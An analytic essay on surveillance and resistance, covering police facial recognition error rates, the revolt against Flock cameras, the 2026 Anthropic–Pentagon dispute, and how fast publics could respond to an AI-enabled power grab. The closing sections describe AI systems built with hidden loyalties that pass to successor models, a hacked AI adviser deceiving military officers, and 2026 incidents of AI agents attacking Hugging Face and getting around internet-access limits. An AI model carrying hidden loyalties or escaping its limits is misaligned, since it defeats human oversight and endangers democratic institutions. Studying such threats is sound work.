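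| Deployment | Faces or passers-by | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 170 | About 2,800 |
| Hampshire, one year | 406,001 | 26 | About 15,600 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | About 20,600 |

Two of Suffolk's four arrests happened during a deployment in which the software raised no alerts. The Home Office says crime fell in Croydon during the pilot, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the cameras caused the fall.

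The error rate of police facial recognition depends on whether false alerts are counted as a share of the people scanned or as a share of all alerts. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC software that the Met uses. With a watchlist of 10,000 and one common setting, the software recognized 89 percent of the people on the list and raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 people who were not on it. At those rates, if 100,000 people passed a camera and 20 of them were on the watchlist, the software would flag about 18 of the 20 and about 17 other people. Almost half of the alerts would be wrong, although only about 0.02 percent of the crowd would be wrongly flagged.

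The Met now uses a stricter setting, and its alerts are far more accurate. Its last annual report recorded 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, or about one in 200 of all alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, though ten cases are too few to measure bias. A stricter setting also misses more wanted people, and nobody knows how many the system has missed.

Retrospective searches are more common and less accurate. British police run more than 25,000 a month, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Tests of the software they used, published in December 2025, found that at one lower setting, searches for people who weren't in the database wrongly produced a match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for black people. The Home Office plans to offer forces a newer program in 2027, and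 says independent testers found it highly accurate and free of bias (Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*).

In January 2026, officers mistakenly arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a facial recognition match, and held him for nearly ten hours. Police say a human checks every match, and Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. People who have just seen the software's suggestion may find it hard to judge a face independently.

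Police may also need the software less than its supporters suggest. Mike Neville, a former Met detective, found that the force identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, 2,126 of them with facial recognition. People identified the other 80 percent. Neville founded a police unit that does this work by eye, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the numbers came from a freedom of information request.

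### Face scans by immigration officers

In May 2025, US immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches government databases. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in late June, less than two months later. Senators asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to stop using it in September 2025, and Illinois and Chicago challenged it in a lawsuit in January 2026, but officers were still stopping people on the street to scan them in June 2026.

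Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has misidentified people and that officers have used it on American citizens. ICE was planning to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. The system would keep the data for 15 years, according to the ACLU.

The local strategy that worked in San Francisco can't do much about ICE's use of facial recognition. City ordinances don't bind federal officers, so ICE can install an app on its phones without a city council's approval. Opponents have to persuade Congress or a federal court, where the administration can resist for years.

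### The revolt against Flock cameras

The local strategy has worked far better against Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that rents out networked cameras. Its cameras record the license plate, color and other features of every passing car, and police can search records from other places as well as their own. Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities by August 2026. The cameras mainly read license plates, but Senator Josh Hawley revealed in September that they can also capture people inside cars and that police can search the database with a picture of a person, according to The Post Millennial's *Midterm voters reject Flock surveillance cameras amid privacy concerns*.

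Many towns had cameras for years before residents paid attention. WOWO's *Fort Wayne City Council Votes Down Flock Camera Contract Renewal* (2026) quotes a councilman in the Indiana city who said people had been "mass surveilled" for several years without knowing the extent of it. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local officers were searching Flock's camera network on behalf of immigration agents. Flock barred federal agencies from its national search tool that August, according to Jacobs's *A number of US cities are pulling the plug*, but councils had already begun to cancel contracts.

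Networked cameras then came to the attention of a much larger audience on 8 February 2026, 25 years after the scans in Tampa, when the Amazon-owned doorbell company Ring advertised its Search Party feature during the Super Bowl. The feature uses AI to look for a lost dog in footage from neighbors' cameras, and many viewers immediately thought of it being used to search for people. Ring had also announced a partnership with Flock that would have let police request footage from its customers. Ring kept Search Party, but the companies canceled the partnership four days after the broadcast. Ring said the partnership would have taken more time and resources than expected. It was also easy to abandon because it had not started yet.

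Several groups count the contracts that governments have ended, and their totals differ because they define an ending differently.

| Count | Period | Contracts ended or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82, including 39 in 2026 |
| DeFlock | January to August 2026 | 149 |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | 214, including 90 in August |
| Secure Justice | 2026, up to early December | About 300 |

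Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* explains that the group, which Hofer now runs, relies on volunteers and dates each case by the vote or announcement, so some of the cameras may have stayed on for months afterward. All the counts still rise steeply in 2026. Smalley's (2026) *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* describes restrictions by the Republican governors of Texas and Florida, but these came in the last days of August, too late to explain most of that month's surge. The surge looks more like councils following each other's example. But news of police officers who had used the cameras to stalk former partners reached all the councils at about the same time, and could have led many of them to act independently.

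Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum argues in Infobae's *Los votantes de una ciudad de Texas ordenaron apagar las cámaras* (2026) that cameras on street corners are easier to object to than invisible data sharing. Camera contracts also expire, which forces councils to vote, much as Section 702's expiry dates force Congress to. The opposition isn't partisan, since Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and the ACLU have made nearly the same complaint.

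On 3 November 2026, voters in League City, a suburb of Houston, rejected the city's Flock license plate cameras by 25,436 votes to 21,673 (Percival, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, 2026). The city began covering its 55 cameras two days later. Its police had said the system aided 305 investigations in a year (PJ Media, *Texas Voters Rejected Flock Plate Readers, but the Mayor Wanted Them Covered*, 2026). Officers might have solved some of those cases anyway, but the help was a real benefit that 46 percent of voters wanted to keep. The system's errors also do real harm. In Los Angeles, an audit found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

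The campaign has hurt Flock. Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* reports that the company laid off 28 percent of its staff in December 2026, after what its founders called its most challenging year. But the 300 governments that left are far fewer than the 6,000 communities with cameras, and not all of them left over privacy. Oberlin, Ohio, is ending its contract because the price went up, according to Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*.

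Many cities have also simply changed suppliers. Denver replaced 110 Flock cameras with 50 from Axon, which already sells body cameras and tasers to police (The Blaze's *Flock off, Axon on* (2026)). When Columbia, Missouri, voted in November 2026 not to renew its Flock contract, the mayor said she would ask the police about alternatives with stronger privacy safeguards, according to KBIA's *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (2026). The same month, voters in York, Maine, banned license plate readers from every company and required a public vote before the town can use any new surveillance technology.

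## The 2026 dispute over AI and domestic surveillance

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's rival OpenAI soon agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work, and on Saturday 28 February 2026 many Americans deleted its app, ChatGPT, in response. This was easier than ending a town's camera contract, because it didn't require a vote. By Monday OpenAI had announced stricter terms.

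### From ultimatum to amended contract

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The dates below for the negotiations and the government's orders come from the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

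| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, some of them within six months |
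| About an hour later | Hegseth calls Anthropic a supply chain risk and tells military contractors to stop doing business with it |
| That night | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announces a deal with the Pentagon |
| 28 February | ChatGPT uninstalls jump, and Claude tops Apple's US download chart |
| 2 March | OpenAI publishes additional limits on surveillance |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives its formal designation as a supply chain risk |
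| 9 March | Anthropic sues |

### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. A Pentagon official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

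Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that a promise to obey the law was not enough because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record might show only that a phone spent an evening at a union hall. AI can match it with millions of others to work out whose phone it was, who else was there and where they all live. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable.

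OpenAI claimed to have the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it can enforce them better than Anthropic could. OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI also said that the law already heavily restricted domestic surveillance by the Pentagon.

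Some outsiders blamed both Anthropic and the government. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, said Anthropic had hyped AI for years before warning against its use in weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. She also faulted the Pentagon for firing people who could have advised it better.

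### How OpenAI's terms changed

OpenAI's first contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". As Axios pointed out, that wording would not have covered location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, the kind of data Amodei had warned about. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, had insisted that the agreement did not permit analyzing such data in bulk, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. But his colleague Noam Brown said the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported.

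The new terms prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement.

This was a clear improvement on paper, but the word "deliberate" leaves room for dispute. An agency that targets foreigners and incidentally collects Americans' messages, as happens under Section 702, could say it never deliberately monitored an American. It is also unclear how firmly the terms exclude the NSA. OpenAI's post says that serving the agency would require a new agreement, while Altman spoke of "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange. Since the work is classified, outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon keeps to the terms.

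OpenAI faced pressure from employees as well as customers. More than 300 Google employees and over 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, according to Computing's *Claude tops App Store as Pentagon deal reshapes AI rivalry*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees also questioned the deal publicly. Altman first explained the new terms in a message to his staff, in which he admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work at a rival, so their objections may have mattered more to him than the uninstalls.

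### The 295 percent rise in uninstalls

The most quoted measure of the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, to almost four times Friday's number. She did not give Friday's number, so the percentage shows that something unusual happened but not how many people took part.

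Lee compared the jump with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous 30 days. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* calls this figure "churn", which would mean that 9 percent of users left every day. At that rate, ChatGPT would have lost about 94 percent of its existing users in a month. The 9 percent can't be steady daily growth in uninstalls either, because uninstalls would then have grown thirteenfold in 30 days.

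An average of daily percentage changes can be positive even when there is no overall growth. If daily uninstalls alternate between 100 and 150, they rise by 50 percent one day and fall by 33 percent the next, which averages about plus 8 percent. The 9 percent figure is therefore compatible with fairly large daily swings. A rise of 295 percent still looks exceptional, but judging how exceptional would require the daily counts.

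Lee also reports that average daily uninstalls of the app from Saturday, 28 February to 3 March were three times their level over the previous 30 days, so the reaction lasted more than one day.

Most users stayed, however. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. Some of the weekend drop was probably normal, because many people use ChatGPT for work or school. People who uninstall the app can also keep their accounts and use the website.

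### Claude's ranking and the QuitGPT pledges

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. Downloads measure new interest in an app, not the size of its audience. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's, so even if Claude had doubled its audience by drawing only ChatGPT users, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 percent of its audience.

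By 5 March the QuitGPT campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had pledged to delete ChatGPT, IBTimes UK reported. That would be about one in 600 of the app's 900 million weekly users worldwide at the time. The pledge count is the campaign's own, and some people who signed may not have deleted the app. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the campaign's Instagram account gained only about 10,000 followers after the news, although following an account is a different kind of support from signing a pledge.

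### Other reasons to switch

Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. Anthropic had advertised at the Super Bowl on 8 February, the same game at which Ring's lost-dog advertisement alarmed viewers, and had mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, reported that Claude ranked 42nd before the advertisements and had stayed in the top ten since. But in Lee's data, Claude was more than 20 places below first on 22 February. The advertising caused most of Claude's rise if Quiroz-Gutierrez is right, but its effect had largely worn off before the dispute if Lee is right. The two may have used different charts, since some reports refer only to the ranking of productivity apps.

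Anthropic had also recently released a feature that let people import what another chatbot had remembered about them. Some users who left ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump. The United States also attacked Iran that same Saturday, which probably made any deal with the military more controversial.

Of these, only the attack on Iran readily explains why uninstalls nearly quadrupled overnight. The advertisements were three weeks old, and Brockman's donation was not new. One-star reviews of ChatGPT also rose 775 percent that Saturday, and many criticized the military's use of AI. OpenAI's deal was very likely the main cause of the uninstalls, though the war may have added to them.

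### Two courts, two rulings

The lawsuits lasted much longer than the surge in uninstalls. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Established civil liberties groups joined in quickly. That March, the ACLU and CDT asked to support Anthropic in the appeals court in Washington (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

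In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Her evidence included an email about the contract that Michael sent on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation. He wrote, "I think we are very close here." She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

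The Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude in advance to refuse tasks the military considered authorized. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

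Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". Both courts could therefore be right about their own statutes, but their accounts of the government's motive conflict. Lin attributed the government's action to Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term.

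On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings before.

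Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude, which Lin's ruling allows. MeriTalk reported that the replacement was about two-thirds complete in June. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified work to other models by October.

### The lasting effects on users and the law

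Sensor Tower's figures from that week can't show whether the people who left ChatGPT later came back. A later count of total users wouldn't show this either, because new users could have replaced those who left. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same phones or accounts for several months.

OpenAI has kept its limits on surveillance, at least in public. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company restated those limits in July and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

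But a contract with OpenAI restricts only how the government uses OpenAI's services. The government can still use another company's model to analyze data it has bought or collected, unless that company's contract or a law prevents it. Neither court had to decide whether buying Americans' data without a warrant was legal. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying much of this data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Section 702, under which the government collects messages itself, lapsed in June 2026 for other reasons, and the collection continued.

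### Resistance or consumer choice

The reaction followed a public quarrel with a deadline, in which one named company refused and another signed a deal the same night. People could take a side without understanding data brokers. The threat was not newly discovered, because news of the dispute had been circulating since January and people had been able to read for years that agencies buy personal data.

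Taking a side also required little money or effort. Claude had a free version and a $20 monthly plan, people were posting guides to switching, and the whole process took minutes. After Snowden's disclosures, by contrast, many Americans thought it would be hard to find tools to protect their privacy. Switching chatbots also avoids much of the collective action problem, because each person gets a working product and the satisfaction of having acted, even if no one else switches.

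Some of the people who switched objected to surveillance. Others objected to military AI in general, and for them Claude was an odd choice, since the military already used it widely and Anthropic wanted to keep working with the Pentagon. Many probably just preferred a company that had stood up to Trump, or were curious about an app in the news. Sensor Tower's data record what people did on their phones but not why, so they can't show how large each group was.

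Seven weeks after the uninstalls, the House voted on Section 702, which affects Americans' privacy far more directly than a chatbot contract. No comparable surge of public pressure preceded the vote. This suggests that only a small group of people were mainly worried about surveillance, or at least that few of them kept campaigning. Calling a member of Congress takes about as long as installing Claude, but the caller gets only a very small chance of changing the law.

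## Timing the response to an AI-enabled power grab

The people who deleted ChatGPT in February 2026 were objecting to a contract that OpenAI, Congress or a court could still change. After an AI-enabled power grab, there might be nobody the public could persuade to reverse it. The public would have to stop it while the people behind it still needed others' cooperation.

### How a small group could take over

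Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse an order or leak it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. The paper considers systems far more capable than those of 2025. Such systems would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

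The leader of a government, army or company could replace staff with AI trained to obey that leader alone. A president might press the army to buy robots that put his orders above the law. A company's chief executive could also tell the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, some of which would eventually run military equipment.

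A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a short lead could become very large once AI does the AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that in the four months after that point, better software alone would bring as much AI progress as three recent years did.

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but very few took place in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever seems to have won. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce victory, and a small part of the army can succeed if the rest believe it has already won.

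When plotters make a coup look certain to succeed, opponents have to show within hours that it isn't, as South Korea's legislators did in 2024. AI could make this harder. Davidson and his coauthors imagine plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of an army's officers rely on, and using it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support.

### Whether people would notice and unite

Almost everyone would lose from an AI-enabled power grab, including most people who are rich and powerful today, so it seems they should unite to prevent it. Rose Hadshar, who wrote *Extreme power concentration* for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, said in an interview with the organization that she thinks people might fail to do so because events move too fast for institutions, or because people don't understand what is happening.

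Her second reason has several parts. Companies and governments could hide what their systems can do. People might rely on AI advisers that subtly favor the companies that built them. War and unemployment would draw attention away, much as newer problems do in Downs's cycle. Citizens might also struggle to tell ordinary collusion among the powerful from a change that means, in Hadshar's words, "I might now lose power forever".

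Slower change would not necessarily solve the problem. In one of her examples, elections continue, but nobody has a job and voters choose the candidate who offers the best state payments. A few executives make the other important decisions. If people keep getting richer, the public may never recognize the threat.

Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may never become that capable, or automated research may speed up progress only a little, in which case rival companies would keep up with the leader. Voters, journalists and civil society groups will fight to keep their power if they can tell they are losing it. Would-be rulers may also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. In the interview, she agreed that manual workers might gain bargaining power for a while before robots replaced them, giving the public time to strengthen its institutions.

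Rivalry between companies is only a partial safeguard, because a president could buy obedient systems from several of them. The case for relying on voters and civil society is stronger, since they have reversed abuses before. But they first have to find out what is going on, which took years with the secret surveillance programs.

### Comparing the delays with the point of no return

The public's response can succeed only if

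concealment + recognition + mobilization + correction < T

where T is the time from the start of the power grab until nobody can reverse it. Where the delays overlap, the total time from the start to the correction replaces the sum. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, as the protesters in Belarus found.

Nobody knows T for an AI-enabled power grab, because none has happened. The three calculations below are not forecasts. They use times from real cases to illustrate how long a power grab would have to stay reversible for a similar response to work.

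### An open seizure

A president who sends troops into parliament reveals the threat himself, so the concealment and recognition delays are close to zero. The remaining delays can last hours or years. South Korea's government lifted martial law after about six hours, and Nepal's prime minister resigned five days after his government blocked social media. After General Chun's takeover in 1980, South Koreans waited seven years for direct presidential elections.

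South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis shows how little time there may be to respond to a power grab. Legislators voted to lift martial law 2 hours and 39 minutes after President Yoon declared it. Soldiers might have reached the National Assembly after only 1 hour and 22 minutes if a colonel had not delayed their helicopters.

Suppose an automated force had arrived at that earlier time and cleared the chamber in 30 minutes:

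1 h 22 min + 30 min = 1 h 52 min

The vote would have come 47 minutes too late. The 30-minute figure is a guess, but the vote would have been too late for any figure below 77 minutes.

The public would then have had to rely on slower methods, such as mass protest. These also work partly because soldiers hesitate and workers can strike, which would matter little to a ruler who had automated both the army and the economy. But a ruler who had automated only some elite units would still need other people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions that after a coup in Ghana, the military handed power back because the rest of society was so dissatisfied.

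### A stepwise extension of power

Davidson considers established democracies more vulnerable to an elected leader who removes checks one at a time, and cites Venezuela and Hungary as examples. Hungarians have since shown that voters can reverse this process, though they took 16 years to remove Orbán.

A fast response might combine the shortest relevant times from earlier cases. The slow one follows Hungary from the election of 2010.

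| Stage | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | 7 months (US phone records) | 16 years for recognition and mobilization together |
| Mobilization, up to a winning vote | 2 years 2 months (Hungary after the pardon scandal) | |
| Correction | 1 year (shortest estimate for drafting Hungary's new constitution) | 1 year 6 months (longest estimate) |
| Total | 3 years 9 months | 17 years 6 months |

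The fast total is probably too optimistic. Hungarians already had 14 years of complaints against Orbán when the pardon scandal began. Many supporters of a governing party may also excuse each step, and drafting a constitution is only part of undoing a leader's changes.

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, estimated in 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. If that trend held, a four-year presidential term would include twelve doublings. A leader might begin a term with software that drafts letters and end it with software that can run much of a ministry, although the ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into political power.

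Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Davidson and his coauthors point out that cheap AI labor would let a leader enforce tax or licensing rules against opponents while leaving allies alone. A leader could also replace the staff of an electoral commission. The time available to respond, T, then effectively ends with the last election that the opposition can still win. Hungary's opposition lost three elections under Orbán's rules before it won the fourth, so a public that responds slowly needs elections to stay winnable for a long time.

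### A hidden seizure

The worst case for the public is a seizure in which a few people plant secret loyalties in AI systems that the government later buys. The six surveillance programs described earlier stayed hidden for between 4 years 2 months and 30 years. If the shortest of these times were followed by a response as fast as the one to the phone records program, which took about two and a half years from the first Guardian story, the total would be

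4 years 2 months + 2 years 6 months = 6 years 8 months

Those programs also had staff who could leak. Grimes's exposure model gives a rough estimate of the chance of exposure with far fewer such staff. Suppose the seizure becomes irreversible after three years. The secret must then come out within six months if the public again needs two and a half years to respond, or within 35 months if the public needs only one month. The table gives the chance of exposure by each deadline. In each range, the lower figure uses Grimes's leak rate for PRISM and the higher one his rate for the FBI laboratory scandal.

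| Insiders | Exposed within 6 months | Exposed within 35 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% to 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.02% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 6.8% |
| 30,000 | 5.6% to 39% | 29% to 95% |

If ten insiders know of the plot, even a public that could respond in a month would almost certainly hear of it too late. Increasing the number of insiders helps far more than speeding up courts and legislatures.

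The leak rates are very uncertain, and the model leaves out exposure by outsiders, such as auditors who find a hidden loyalty in an AI system. But the plotters might have less to hide than the NSA did, because nobody would see anything unusual until the systems received their orders. In a fictional scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the head of a national AI project reveals his control over the army's robots only when they surround the White House. In that case, the concealment delay equals T, and the public has no time to respond.

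### Facial recognition and protest in China

AI already affects how easily people can mobilize. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of unrest across China with local police purchases of facial recognition. They found that police bought substantially more in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it worked. The study instead used weather that tends to bring on unrest. The same weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other government bodies had no such effect, which suggests that the policing technology itself made the difference.

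Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This is an early, modest version of replacing the people who might hesitate. The purchases also helped the industry. Companies were producing about 49 percent more software two years after their first contract from an area with recent unrest.

Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability. Their result also concerns local unrest, whereas the November 2022 protests against pandemic restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities at once. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe protesters holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words to detect. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, though the economy was also under strain. It later detained some protesters.

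### Why prediction often fails

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that software can't reliably pick out future dissidents because there are so few of them. Suppose ten people in a city of a million are planning an uprising, and a program classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will find most of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. As with facial recognition, a stricter setting would flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the real targets.

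People also change their behavior once they know what the software looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank customers' pandemic health codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. This made the system's misuse obvious and added to public anger.

These limits apply mainly to prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people and help officials sort through leads. Identifying someone filmed at a march is much easier than predicting who will organize the next one, and it may be enough to deter the person filmed from marching again.

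Their argument also assumes that punishing innocent people harms a government. Today it does, because angry citizens can strike, protest or stop cooperating. A ruler with an automated army could tolerate far more false alarms. Iran shows how much repression still depends on people. Cameras that detected women without headscarves did not end their defiance, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests across the country. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived with help from foreign militias and through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

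### Argentina's threat to identify protesters

A government can discourage protest just by threatening to identify people. On 14 December 2023, days after President Javier Milei took office, Argentina's security ministry issued a protocol for breaking up demonstrations that block traffic (the date is from *Argentina*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie). The government also said welfare recipients would lose their benefits if police arrested or identified them while they were blocking a road. Security minister Patricia Bullrich said police would film the first big march "so that we can later identify" protesters, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Tension as government threatens to cut protesters’ welfare ahead of key march*.

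Thousands marched anyway on 20 December. The government then said it would charge the organizers tens of thousands of dollars for the security forces, according to Inquirer's *Argentine gov't to bill protesters for security costs* (2023). Nobody knows how many more people would have come without the threat of losing welfare. In the threshold models, a penalty like this means a person needs to see a larger crowd before joining, and here the penalty fell hardest on the poor.

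The government later created a security unit for AI and bought a license for Clearview's facial recognition. *Sensing the Surveillance State* (Amnesty International, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people in Buenos Aires, including journalists, activists and pensioners. Some said they now went to fewer protests or chose them more carefully, and others posted less online or moved to safer messaging services. The interviews are evidence that this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Police violence at demonstrations may also have kept people away.

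The ministry says federal police use facial recognition only in active judicial investigations, and JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control* notes that no evidence has surfaced of police using Clearview to identify protesters. That makes the interviews more informative, because people may have changed their behavior out of fear of a tool that nobody had used on them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. They expect such fear to weaken when people see the technology fail, so publicizing its errors might bring some protesters back.

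### AI as an aid to investigators and organizers

AI can also help the public notice threats and mobilize sooner. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) describes human rights groups that use AI to sort evidence of abuses, including satellite images and social media posts from the war in Syria. Journalists could use the same methods to sort through a large leak. In Venezuela, media organizations had AI-generated newscasters present reports on the political crisis after the disputed election of July 2024, which protected the real reporters from retaliation. Chatbots can answer supporters' questions while organizers do other work.

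Governments usually get new tools before activists do. Cevallos, who works for CANVAS, a group that trains nonviolent activists, says activists often don't get the money and training they need until a year or more after a new technology becomes widely available. In a CANVAS survey of activists and partners, 97 percent wanted to learn more about using AI. That figure probably overstates interest among activists in general, since people connected to a training group tend to want training.

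AI may therefore help most against power grabs that happen openly or step by step, where people already have something to investigate or oppose. It can sort through leaked documents in hours, for example, but only after someone has leaked them.

### How quickly AI incidents came out in 2026

Several accidents at AI companies in 2026 give a rough idea of how fast news of serious problems gets out.

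| Incident | Start | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations during tests | April | 30 July, by Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| An OpenAI agent gets around limits on its internet access | 20 September | By 25 September, by OpenAI | 5 days at most |

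The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from reports by Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a fuller account on 26 August, reporting that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The public learned of the attack in five days but waited more than six weeks for an independent explanation.

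These times are shorter than the years it took to expose secret surveillance, but they are a poor guide to how fast people would notice a deliberate plot. Nobody at the companies had planned the attacks, and the first one had an outside victim who could report it. A chief executive who planted a secret loyalty in the company's AI would give customers no reason to complain. The table also omits incidents that are still secret.

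### Whistleblower protection

Davidson and his coauthors propose secure channels and protection from retaliation for people who report a plot at an AI company. To be useful, the protection should also cover handing over documents, since the NSA's early critics mostly lacked them.

But encouraging whistleblowers achieves little if hardly anyone knows the secret. With ten insiders, the chance of exposure would be only 2.4 percent a year, even at ten times the leak rate in the FBI laboratory scandal. With 1,000 insiders, it would be about 22 percent a year at the scandal's actual rate.

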